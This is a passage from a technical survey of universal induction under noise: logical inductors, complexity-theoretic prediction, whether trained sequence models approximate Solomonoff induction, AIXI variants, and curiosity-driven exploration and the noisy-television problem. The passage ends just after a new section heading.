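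The limit on possible losses rules out the gambler's strategy. To profit from the second special stretch as the rival did, a trader would have to buy trillions of shares before learning whether any of them pay. If the bit turned out to be 0, it would lose trillions of dollars, and later stretches would put even more at risk. A trader with a fixed budget can buy only a few shares per stretch, which amounts to betting on separate coin flips, and at a price of 50 cents those bets bring no profit on average. If the price stayed near 67 cents instead, a cautious trader could make unlimited gains by selling a few shares in each stretch.

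Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out. The rule may use the market's own prices. They prove that if an efficient program can generate such a sequence, and each sentence in it is provable or refutable, then the market's price for the n-th sentence on day n also tends to p.

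This first theorem does not cover long repetitions. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false. At the end of the block of 1,000, that block makes up 90 per cent of all the sentences so far. The proportion of true sentences keeps swinging forever, so the sequence fails the test. A forecaster who correctly says 50 per cent will also look badly calibrated most of the time.

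A second theorem deals with the blocks by restricting the test. For each day n, choose a later day d(n) by which the n-th sentence has been settled. The rule may pick only a limited number of sentences between day n and day d(n), so it cannot fill its sample with copies of one unresolved bit. If the frequency is 1/2 in the sample picked by every such patient rule, the prices tend to 1/2, even within the blocks. The target frequency may also vary from sentence to sentence, which allows for sequences like the first counterexample, with 1/3 at even positions and 4/9 at odd ones. The market avoids the distortion in that example because traders keep trading old sentences. When f(5) becomes known, the price of "E(5) = 1" can change without moving the price of "E(100) = 1".

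Because the rules can depend on the inductor's prices, the bits must be unpredictable to any algorithm with the same running time as the inductor, which is much slower than its traders. Bits that take 2ⁿ steps to compute may not be hard enough to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits of π at positions that grow as fast as the Ackermann function, which outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

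For bits that are neither pseudorandom nor easy to predict, the guarantee depends on feedback. The average difference between forecast and outcome tends to zero on any subsequence where an efficient program can work out each outcome before the next forecast is due. If feedback is slower, the theory guarantees only that this average keeps returning close to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the forecasts may be guesswork on badly behaved sequences. They also call the algorithm impractical because it converges very slowly.

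### When efficient prediction is possible

In both of Garrabrant's examples, the source of the bits has far more time than the predictor. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, study the opposite case. An unknown s-bit program produces a sequence of symbols within t steps, possibly using coin flips, and the learner may run for time polynomial in t. The learner succeeds if its predicted distribution for the next symbol is within ε of the true one at all but a fraction δ of the positions.

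One algorithm provably succeeds for every such source, provided that an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. If the learner knows the sequence's length in advance, about s/(ε²δ) symbols are enough. For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about a million symbols, ignoring constants. This version's running time grows steeply as δ shrinks. Even with unlimited time, any learner needs at least about s/ε² + s/δ symbols, or 110,000 in this example.

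The condition is strong. It would hold if NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check, were also easy to solve on average. But it would rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography depends on them. A one-way function can be used to build a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long pseudorandom stream. After enough output, the past bits nearly determine the seed, so the true probability of the next bit is close to 0 or 1, yet no efficient predictor can do better than a forecast of 1/2. Garrabrant counts that forecast as correct, but it fails Hirahara and Nanashima's definition, so no efficient predictor can meet that definition for every source if cryptography is secure.

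Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any unproved assumption, that efficient prediction of the next bit to any constant accuracy is possible exactly when the average length of an efficient code exceeds the entropy of the source by no more than a small fraction of the sequence's length. The entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode the source's output when computing time is unlimited. The efficient code splits the sequence into short blocks and encodes each with a fast program that can read the earlier blocks.

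| Source | Entropy in bits | Length of an efficient code | Efficient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0s | 0 | a small fraction of a million | possible, near certainty |
| fair coin flips | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | possible, at 1/2 |
| secure generator with a 1,000-bit seed | at most 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | impossible |

Coin flips cause no difficulty, because nothing can compress them and 1/2 is the true probability. Only pseudorandom bits leave a large gap between the two code lengths.

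The proof gives an explicit algorithm that succeeds, to constant accuracy, on any source where some efficient predictor succeeds. It runs random programs that can read all the earlier blocks, keeps those whose output begins with the bits seen so far in the current block, and uses their next bit as the prediction. The blocks have to be short because a random program matches ten given bits about once in a thousand tries, but a hundred bits only about once in 10³⁰. Hirahara and Nanashima expect the algorithm to be too slow for practical use because of large hidden constants.

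*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, applies the method to classification with noisy labels. A polynomial-time rule of *s* bits determines the correct label of each input, and noise then flips each label independently with probability *η*. An efficient program, described in a further *a* bits, draws the inputs. If NP is easy on average, an efficient learner can predict the observed label with probability at least 1 − *η* − *ε* after about (*s* + *a*)/*ε*² examples. With one label in ten flipped, *s* + *a* = 1,000 and *ε* = 0.1, the learner is right at least 80 per cent of the time after about 100,000 examples, compared with a best possible rate of 90 per cent. The bound for an earlier method was about (*s* + *a*)³/*ε*⁸, which is 10¹⁷ examples in this case.

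For films, the term a would again be very large. The result does not cover unrestricted inputs, so it does not settle whether the normalised predictor learns a rule with random exceptions on such inputs. Independent flips are also an easy kind of label noise. Hirahara and Nanashima note that the earlier method, though it needs many examples, can handle more general kinds of noise that theirs cannot.

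## Do trained sequence models inherit these failures?

Large language models are learned predictors of the next word or word fragment in a text. Training adjusts their numerical parameters until their log loss on a large body of data is low. Nobody specifies a list of hypotheses for them, but they can still be compared with the universal predictor, because training for low log loss on sequences from many sources pushes a network towards the Bayesian mixture of those sources. A network that reached this mixture would share its weaknesses. In practice, networks only come close, and the remaining gap matters most for sequences that are rare in training.

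### Training on the outputs of random programs

Suppose we draw 16,000 training sequences from the earlier mixture, which gives weight 1/2 each to a fair coin and to a source that emits only 1s. About 8,000 come from the constant source, and all of these begin with 111. About 1,000 of the coin's sequences also begin with 111, and about half of those continue with a 1. So of the roughly 9,000 sequences that begin with 111, about 8,500 have a 1 next, a share of about 17/18.

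The network receives neither the weights nor the source of any sequence. But average log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the observed frequency, so training pushes the network's forecast after 111 towards 17/18, the same value the Bayesian mixture gives. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through what it computes from the symbols so far. Machine-learning researchers call this in-context learning.

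In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) replaced the two sources with random programs. When a universal machine runs programs generated by coin flips, its outputs follow M, so a network with enough capacity and data would learn M from them. In practice, programs can run forever and print without end, so the researchers limited the programs' length, running time and output.

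Grau-Moya and colleagues also had to decide what to do with programs that stop early. One option is to fill the rest of the sequence with a special padding symbol and train the network to predict that too. The network then learns the plain M, and the probability it gives to padding after a string is the missing mass. The other option is to stop counting the loss where the program's output ends. After a string, the network then learns only from programs that print another symbol, so its target is the normalised predictor. They chose this second option, partly because of the result Lattimore and colleagues had proved for normalised M.

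Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues made interesting ones 137 times as common by sampling some instructions more often than others. They proved that the resulting mixture remains universal if a computable probability measure generates the programs, every finite beginning of a program has a positive probability, and these probabilities shrink to zero as the beginnings get longer.

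The generator has to be a full probability measure, or prediction can fail on noise. Suppose each additional bit divides a program's weight by four instead of two. On fair coin flips, the mixture's probability for the bit that occurs then falls below 1/3 infinitely often. This happens because the program that copies its input now passes only a quarter of its weight to each of the two possible next bits and loses the remaining half.

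### How the networks handled randomness

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested several kinds of network in three sizes. The largest Transformer, the design behind current language models, was tiny by today's standards, with six layers and 256 numbers representing each symbol. Each network trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. The programs were written in a minimal language called BrainPhoque and could run for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks on two other kinds of data.

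| Data | What is random | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| variable-order Markov sources | every bit, with a bias that depends on up to 24 earlier bits | the largest Transformer and LSTM match the ideal predictor |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | the inputs, while a rule fixes the outputs | the largest Transformer does best by a clear margin |
| outputs of random programs | the choice of program | all networks beat a loose upper bound on the ideal loss |

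A variable-order Markov source is a set of biased coins, and the most recent bits determine which coin produces the next bit. The ideal predictor for these sources is a Bayesian mixture that a computer can calculate exactly. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM, an older network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, matched this predictor on 6,000 new sequences. This is good evidence that training can produce near-ideal forecasts under lawful noise.

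The match with M held only at the training length of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. The convergence theorems for M describe its behaviour as sequences grow without bound, so a match over 256 symbols does not guarantee that a network will share that behaviour.

On the algorithmic tasks, Grau-Moya and colleagues scored only the outputs, since the inputs are usually random and predicting them is a poor test of whether a network has learned the task. This keeps dense noise from hiding losses at the patterned positions. On program outputs, the networks' regret rose with the length of the generating program, as expected from the theory. The Transformers trained on these outputs also showed a small gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, which they had not been trained on.

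These results do not settle whether the networks would learn the repeated-bits sequence. If its odd bits are coin flips, the sequence is nearly a variable-order Markov source. After a 0 followed by an odd number of 1s, the next bit must be a 1, but if the number of 1s is even, the next bit can be either. A source that tracks runs of up to four equal bits needs ten contexts. The sampling procedure that Grau-Moya and colleagues describe produces this exact set of contexts with probability 2⁻¹⁹, or about once in 500,000 training sequences, and the ten biases must also come out right. A network can match the ideal predictor on average and still predict a source this rare poorly.

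The random programs may be even less suitable as training data for this case. A short program for a universal machine with an input tape can read new random bits and print each one twice. BrainPhoque programs cannot do this because none of the language's seven instructions reads input, so they have to spell out each random bit and its copy separately. This suggests that even an ideal learner of this training distribution would not become certain of the copies. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not discuss this.

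### Predictable characters among random ones

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used a training source that does take random input. Bloem fed random characters into LSTMs with random parameters, which turned them into partly predictable text, and then fed some of the results through more random LSTMs. He trained a Transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long, and tested it on unseen data without further training.

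Two of his tests mix random bits with bits determined by them. In the "bits" test, each block contains ten random bits, then 20 bits computed from those ten by logical operations, then a separator. The "bitsflip" test alternates six random bits with the same six bits in reverse order.

| Test | Noise density | Loss of a perfect predictor | Loss of a predictor that treats all bits as fair |
|---|---|---|---|
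| bits | 0.5 | about 0.32 bits per character | about 1 bit |
| bitsflip | 1 | 0.5 bits per character | 1 bit |

Bloem reports that his model did not solve bitsflip, although he thinks a truly universal model should have no trouble with it. The model did better than chance on every dataset, where chance is 8 bits per character for an alphabet of 256. It did better than a simple model that counts which characters follow which in the same context on English, German and program code, but worse on most of the artificial datasets. Larger models did better on the real data.

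The noise itself cannot explain the failure on bitsflip. A context of 512 characters contains about 250 determined bits. Each one favours the reversal rule over the fair-coin hypothesis by a factor of two, so an ideal mixture would become confident in the rule even if it started with 2^200 times less weight. Either such rules had too little weight in the training data or the Transformer did not learn to use the evidence. Bloem's score averages over random and determined characters, but it still limits how large the loss on the determined ones can be, because no predictor can expect to lose less than one bit on a fair coin flip. A score of 0.6 on bitsflip would mean an average loss of at most 0.2 bits on the determined characters.

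Neither Bloem nor Grau-Moya and colleagues varied the noise density while keeping the rule the same, which would directly test whether noise prevents a network from detecting a pattern. No one seems to have published a test of a trained network on the repeated-bits sequence, with odd bits either random or chosen by an opponent, and Bitsflip is the closest case.

### Small average error and large errors in rare environments

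All of these networks fall somewhat short of the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied how much of the mixture's guarantee survives this shortfall. Let ξ be the mixture that generates the training data and ρ the trained network. They call ρ an approximation with gap η if

D(ξ ‖ ρ) ≤ η,

where D is ρ's expected total log loss minus ξ's, in bits, on sequences drawn from ξ. The gap covers the whole sequence. A network whose loss is 0.001 bits per symbol above the minimum has a gap of 1 bit over 1,000 symbols.

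Each source in the mixture is an environment, which has a weight w(μ). Li and Teng measure error by adding up the expected squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities of both possible bits, which gives twice the sum in Solomonoff's theorem as stated earlier. If S(μ, ρ) is this total for the environment μ, then

average of S(μ, ρ) − S(μ, ξ) ≤ η ln 2,

where the average uses the training weights. With a gap of 0.01 bits, imperfect training adds at most 0.007 to the average error.

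The proof uses the fact that, after any given string, ξ's forecast is the average of the environments' forecasts, weighted by each environment's probability given that string. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any other number equals their variance plus the squared distance from that number to their average. Replacing ξ's forecast with ρ's therefore increases the mean squared distance from the environments' forecasts by exactly the squared difference between ξ's and ρ's forecasts.

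For a single environment the guarantee is much weaker:

S(μ, ρ) ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w(μ)) + η / w(μ)).

The first term is what an exact mixture would give, up to the constant. The second divides the gap by the environment's weight, so it can be very large for a rare environment. For an environment with weight 2⁻²⁰, the exact mixture has a total error of at most 14, but with a gap of 0.01 bits the bound rises to about 11,500.

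Li and Teng show that the second term is unavoidable by constructing a bad predictor. It matches the mixture ξ everywhere except after one string, which ξ produces with probability 2⁻²⁰. After that string, it predicts 1/2 for each of the next 10,485 bits along one continuation. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of loss, and the training data reach it with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so the total expected loss added is below 0.01 bits. In an environment that always begins with this string and follows that continuation, the predictor makes all 10,485 bad forecasts, each with a squared error of 1/2, for a total of about 5,240. If that environment has weight 2⁻²⁰, it adds only 0.005 to the average error over all environments.

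For M's class of environments, the worst cases Li and Teng use begin with an incompressible string and then continue with zeros forever. Such an environment is rare only because of the noise at its start. The rule for predicting the zeros is extremely simple, but a predictor with a very low training loss can still fail to apply it after that particular string.

Lawful noise gives some protection here too. If the shortest program for the source that flips 30 coins and then prints zeros has 20 bits, the expected total error on that source is at most about 11,500 when the gap is 0.01 bits. At least one 30-bit string has a probability of 2⁻³⁰ or less under the mixture, and after such a string the constructed predictor can fail for about 10.7 million bits, with a total error of 5.4 million. Errors that large can follow at most about one in 470 of the strings the coins produce, since otherwise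 the average would exceed the bound. But someone who can choose the string can pick a bad one. This calculation applies Li and Teng's theorems to a case they do not discuss.

They also prove a bound for groups of environments. Suppose we test the network only on a group that makes up some share of the training data, with its members in the same relative proportions as in training. The table gives the bound on the network's average additional error, compared with an ideal predictor for the group, when the gap is 0.01 bits.

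| Group's share of the training data | Bound on the average additional error |
|---|---|
| all of it | 0.007 |
| one in 100 | 8.9 |
| one in 10,000 | 129 |
| one in a million | 7,560 |

A developer can therefore strengthen the guarantee for a neglected group by giving it a larger share of the data, but this weakens the guarantee for everything else. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add synthetic data for important but rare tasks. They also suggest labelling the training data by category and minimising the excess loss of the worst category.

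Another proposal is to minimise the average of the square, or some higher power, of the sequence's log loss. This greatly reduces the penalty for small weights. Squaring replaces the ratio η/w with its square root, where η now measures the gap in the new objective. But noisy sequences have a high log loss under any predictor, so squaring gives them more influence. The predictor that minimises this objective also differs from ξ, since it moves probability from likely sequences to unlikely ones.

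The theorems concern the gap in expected loss, but a developer has only a finite training set. Li and Teng show that the error this adds shrinks exponentially as the number of independent training sequences grows. In their proof, though, the rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For 256-bit sequences from a mixture that includes a fair coin, that square is at most 2⁻⁵¹², so the result gives no useful guarantee for any realistic training set.

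Li and Teng suggest that their results help explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but badly in rare situations. The theorems show that low average loss permits such failures, but not that training produces them. Li and Teng construct the bad predictor in their proof by altering its forecasts at one chosen place, and the paper contains no experiments. They used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them.

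### Which failures can carry over

Missing mass does not arise in an ordinary network, because its last step, softmax, turns its scores into probabilities that sum to one. The failure that Lattimore and colleagues proved for the plain M therefore has no direct counterpart in such a network. A partial exception is a model with an end-of-text symbol, which can take probability away from the next word just as the padding symbol does. Rescaling the other probabilities removes the effect.

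The normalised predictor succeeds on patterned positions, but a trained network may not. The proof of that success uses programs that check a rule on outputs of any length, whereas Grau-Moya and colleagues generated their training data with programs limited to 1,000 steps and 256 symbols. Nobody seems to have proved a similar theorem for a mixture of such limited programs, and the trained networks only approximate that mixture.

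The remaining comparisons are inferences from the theory, since no published experiment appears to have tested them on trained networks.

Trained sequence models should also learn slowly when patterned bits are sparse, and a limited context makes this worse. M can use any number of past symbols, so when the noise is well modelled, a lower density of patterned bits only delays its learning. A network that sees at most 512 symbols can reach that limit before it has seen enough patterned bits. The next table is based on the assumption that each patterned bit doubles the odds in favour of the correct rule over a rival that treats every bit as a fair coin flip.

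| Noise bits per patterned bit | Patterned bits in 512 symbols | Largest disadvantage that the rule can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2²⁵⁶ to 1 |
| 9 | 51 | 2⁵¹ to 1 |
| 99 | 5 | 32 to 1 |

At the highest density, the network can infer the rule only if training has already made that rule quite likely. Current language models have far longer contexts, but the same limit applies to them at a correspondingly higher density.

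A network could also miss a pattern because it models the surrounding noise badly. Suppose half of its training sequences come from hypothesis A, which mixes copied bits with noise that is 90 per cent 1s, and half come from hypothesis B, which treats every bit as a fair coin flip. We then test the network on sequences with two fair noise bits for each copied bit. The ideal mixture of A and B puts most of its weight on B and gives each copied bit a probability of about 1/2, so a network that has learned the mixture well should make the same mistake.

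This prediction is reliable only for the start of the sequence. With 64 million training sequences, about one of those from B would happen to copy the first 25 patterned bits. Beyond that point, the training data contain practically no examples of copying among fair noise, so log loss does not determine what the network predicts. Depending on its design and the training procedure, it might keep predicting 1/2, or it might detect the copying and do better than the mixture. A small Transformer would be enough to test this.

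Losses can move between positions in the same way. If a network were trained equally on the hypotheses E and O, each of which fixes half the positions at 0, about 60 of its 64 million training sequences would begin with forty 0s. Log loss would therefore train it to match the mixture's behaviour for at least the first few dozen symbols, and to give the correct even bit a probability of only 2/3.

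Ordinary next-symbol prediction avoids the problem of repeated unresolved bits because the network sees each symbol before predicting the next. The problem can arise when a developer trains or selects a model on forecasts whose outcomes arrive late. If 10,000 questions all depend on one election, for example, one lucky guess counts 10,000 times, as in Garrabrant's second counterexample. Li and Teng's result for finite data assumes independent training sequences, so copies of one sequence would not count as additional evidence under it.

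Because a network is computable, it also lacks M's protection against ordinary programs that choose the free bits. Anyone who has a network's parameters can run it on different free bits and keep the ones that most worsen its predictions of the patterned bits. Such a search may easily produce failures of a kind that has probability zero for M under lawful noise.

### Whether universal induction describes trained models

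The strength of these inferences depends on whether trained networks resemble universal induction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the theory is the only known explanation of how a general learner can succeed on new problems.

Their argument begins with the No Free Lunch theorems. Suppose an unknown function maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we learn that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit these data, equal numbers give each possible value at 0. Most people would guess that the function maps 0 to 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, calculated with remainders after division by 19, also fits the data and maps 0 to 9. The data alone give no reason to prefer the simple guess, so the learner has to start with some preference among functions.

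A learner cannot get its first preference among functions from past success, because learning from past problems which functions to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for short programs, where "short" is relative to the information the learner already has. For example, a short program with access to the web can download a complete language model. They call the resulting predictor M^q, where q is the existing information, and prove that its regret against any rival predictor is at most a constant plus the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in q. Storing an endless list of random bits unrelated to the data therefore gives a rival no advantage.

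This bound holds on every sequence, even one an adversary chooses, so it covers unrestricted bits. Like other regret bounds, however, it limits only total log loss. The theorem therefore supports the claim that no realistic method beats M^q by much overall, but it does not establish how well M^q predicts at the positions that matter.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that actual networks behave like M^q as preliminary. They cite work suggesting that neural networks favour simple functions. In one result, a wide network of a basic type with randomly chosen parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrow network resembles a short program, but Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether this preference extends to all short programs or what it means for practical training methods.

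A 2025 paper argues that in-context learning in language models resembles Solomonoff induction specifically, while others have compared it to Bayesian inference more generally. Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2024 that one could see the in-context abilities of language models as a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They added that they could not guarantee that their own networks had its universality.

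Ebtekar and colleagues argue that those networks' good performance on new sequences cannot come from the synthetic data alone. Training on program outputs determines a network's behaviour only on the sequences it has seen, so a network could fit all of them and still do anything on new ones. They conclude that researchers should study the inductive biases a network has before it sees any data. The same reasoning applies to copying among fair noise, where the training data run out after about 25 copied bits.

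Ebtekar and colleagues list Sterkenburg among the critics of treating Solomonoff induction as a gold standard, but they accept much of his doubt about its preference for simplicity. They agree that description length can express almost any preference, and reply that if the learner has a better machine, that machine will be part of the information in q. This makes the choice of machine matter less, but it also makes the guarantee depend on what a particular learner already knows.

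Sterkenburg's objection about computability is harder to answer for trained models. Ebtekar and colleagues grant Putnam's argument that any computable predictor can be beaten by a rival with about the same running time. They defend M^q as an ideal for unlimited computing power and set aside the trade-off between computing time and data, but a trained network has limited computing power. Any resemblance it has to M^q must hold on the sequences that actually occur, and Li and Teng's theorems show that a predictor can match M^q closely on average and still make very large errors on a rare sequence of noise followed by a simple rule.

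## Agents that act in noisy environments

A predictor that also chooses actions produces part of its own data. Its history has the form

a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ a₃ e₃ …

where each a is an action and each e is a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent has to predict the percepts but not the actions, so the actions take the place of the free odd bits in the repeated-bits sequence.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat an agent's own actions as unrestricted bits because a universal mixture may contain no hypothesis that describes how the actions arise. Finding the best action under the mixture is a harder problem, in terms of computability, than running any hypothesis in it. They therefore look for guarantees that hold for every sequence of actions.

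### Treating actions as given

Hutter introduced AIXI, an ideal agent built on universal induction, in 2000. Each of its hypotheses is an environment ν, which assigns a probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) to the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. AIXI mixes all the environments that a program can approximate from below, giving more weight to simpler ones. It considers every possible course of future actions and percepts and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't expect to be part of the game's simulation.

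This mixture conditions on the agent's actions, so choosing an action does not change the weights. Dominance holds for each sequence of actions separately, so if a k-bit program computes a deterministic environment, the mixture's total log loss on the percepts is at most about k bits, whatever the agent does.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

A real agent is part of the world it acts in, and the same laws produce both its percepts and its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study joint AIXI, which applies M to the whole history and forecasts the next percept e with M(e | history, a). In joint AIXI, an action can change the weights before the agent sees any result.

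Suppose the prior puts half its weight on the hypothesis that a button gives a reward and the agent presses it nine times in ten, and half on the hypothesis that the button does nothing and the agent presses it one time in ten. If the agent presses the button, a mixture that treats actions as given assigns the reward a probability of 1/2. The joint predictor assigns it 9/10, because the press is evidence for the hypothesis that makes it more likely. Evidential decision theory evaluates actions in this way, by what they indicate as well as by what they cause. The effect disappears if the prior treats the agent's policy and the environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter show that joint prediction from such a prior recovers AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor.

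Because actions affect the weights, they can also act as noise. A hypothesis that is right about the environment loses weight if it predicts the actions badly, just as hypothesis A lost to the fair coin. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions can fail in what may be the simplest possible environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. The history is then a repeated-bits sequence. By the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues, there is a sequence of actions on which M's predictions of the rewards do not converge to certainty, and the probability M assigns to all the rewards so far tends to zero. Under AIXI's mixture, this probability stays above a fixed positive level.

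Normalising M repairs the predictions in every deterministic environment. The table compares the predictors when an adversary may choose the actions.

| Predictor | Deterministic environments | Environments with random percepts |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI's mixture | converges | converges with probability 1 |
| joint, plain M | can fail | can fail |
| joint, normalised M | converges | unknown |

The unknown case is the open problem of rules with random exceptions, with actions in place of inputs. Even in deterministic environments, the known guarantees differ greatly in strength. If the environment's program responds to every possible history, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's general bound applies to the normalised joint predictor, but the bound grows exponentially with k.

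Wyeth and Hutter caution that joint AIXI might never choose the actions used in their proof. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time, and M converges on the resulting sequence of 1s. It is unknown whether joint AIXI learns to act well in ordinary environments.

Another approach is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agent. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this with reflective AIXI, which uses the same kind of hypothetical oracle as Kusum's predictor. One of reflective AIXI's hypotheses describes how its own actions arise, so there is no longer any reason to treat them as adversarial. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, though the agent still needs unlimited computing time.

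*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions together with their percepts. If the class contains the actual universe, including the agent, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct such a class, which also includes every computable universe.

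They also prove that a universal prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against a copy of itself can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will too. Like Solomonoff's theorem, these convergence results assume that the truth is in the class, so they don't cover unrestricted bits from outside the agent.

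### Actions the agent has never tried

The convergence results in the table cover only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. Suppose an agent always chooses 0 and always receives a reward of 0. The hypotheses "the reward copies the action" and "the reward is always 0" make the same predictions for this history, so their relative weights never change. The agent can predict its rewards perfectly and still not know what would happen if it chose 1.

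One remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for exploring. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, so that it would seek out whatever its model of the world predicts badly. This fails if some errors never shrink. For example, an agent watching random static on a television keeps making errors and collecting the reward. In a second paper that year, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead.

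Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after experiments by Yuri Burda and colleagues in 2018. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes two versions, one in which the television is already on and one in which the agent has a remote control and can switch it on with one of its actions. The second version is worse for exploration because the agent can produce new noise at any time.

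Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, reduced the problem to a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. The pictures in one half of the grid never change, while in the other half a fair coin flip sets each pixel anew at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time, while a neural network learns to predict the picture from the cell's position. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the network's average error on the unchanging pictures.

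| What earns the agent a reward | Error on the unchanging pictures |
|---|---|
| prediction error | 7.11 |
| unfamiliar pictures | 6.84 |
| rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| fall in prediction error after one training step | 2.94 |
| nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| unfamiliar positions | 2.22 |
| prediction error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| prediction error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

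A network that assigned every pixel a probability of 1/2 would have an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. The agent that sought prediction errors therefore learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the grid. Moving at random worked much better, partly because the grid has no obstacles and a random walk soon reaches that half.

Schmidhuber's second proposal also did worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the variability of an estimate based on a single observation. Another possible reason is that training on a random picture reduces the error on that picture without helping to predict the next one, so the agent can still earn a reward from noise.

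Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to predict how much error will remain after training, and subtracts this estimate from the current error. The second network's task is easier because it only needs to learn how unpredictable a cell is. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5 per cent of the true level after about 400 steps. The method also treats patterns that the first network cannot learn, such as pseudorandom bits, as noise. They see this as an efficient use of a limited model, but it could also lead an agent to ignore a pattern that a better model would learn.

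### Surprise and information

Coin flips show why prediction errors are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Suppose an agent starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The next table shows what it should expect from one more flip if half the flips so far came up heads. The information gain is the average reduction in its uncertainty about the bias.

| Flips seen | Expected log loss on the next flip | Expected information gain |
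|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.00072 bits |

Over the first 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the log loss totals about 1,000 bits, and the information gain totals between four and five bits. If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, the expected information gain is zero from the start.

The two quantities are related by an exact equation. Let H(ν) be the expected log loss of someone who knows that ν is the source, and H(ξ) the loss that the mixture expects for itself. Then

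H(ξ) = expected information gain + Σ w(ν) · H(ν),

where w(ν) is the current weight of ν. The last term is the average amount of noise in the hypotheses. In a class of deterministic environments it is zero, so an agent that seeks surprise also seeks information. If the hypotheses contain noise, the agent can obtain a large H(ξ) without learning anything.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that explores its world without external reward, which Orseau placed halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. His proof that the agent explores optimally covers only deterministic environments. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that with random percepts the agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever.

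*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which maximise H(ξ) over their remaining lifetime, from information-seeking agents, which maximise expected information gain. Entropy-seeking agents can fail even without noise if the hypotheses have missing mass, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows with two environments that an agent can tell apart only by taking one particular action.

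In this example, an agent gives equal weight to two possible environments and chooses the action with the higher expected surprise. In both environments, action β gives a 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the interaction. Action α gives a percept with probability 1/10, which is a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other. The expected surprise is 0.1 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 bits from α and 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits from β. The agent therefore chooses β, although it learns nothing from it about which environment it is in. After normalisation, the expected surprise is 1 bit from α and 0 bits from β, so the agent chooses α.

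In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined an information-seeking agent that works for any countable class of environments, including the class of all computable environments with random percepts. They proved that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to traps it could not escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The agent that always chooses 0 cannot do this because it never tries its other action.

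The result applies only to lawful noise, because it assumes that the true environment belongs to the class of hypotheses. If the television showed unrestricted bits, the class might contain no hypothesis that gives them the right probabilities, and the proof would not rule out that the agent keeps watching. The agent is also an ideal, like AIXI, because no program can carry out its calculations exactly.

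### Estimating information gain in practice

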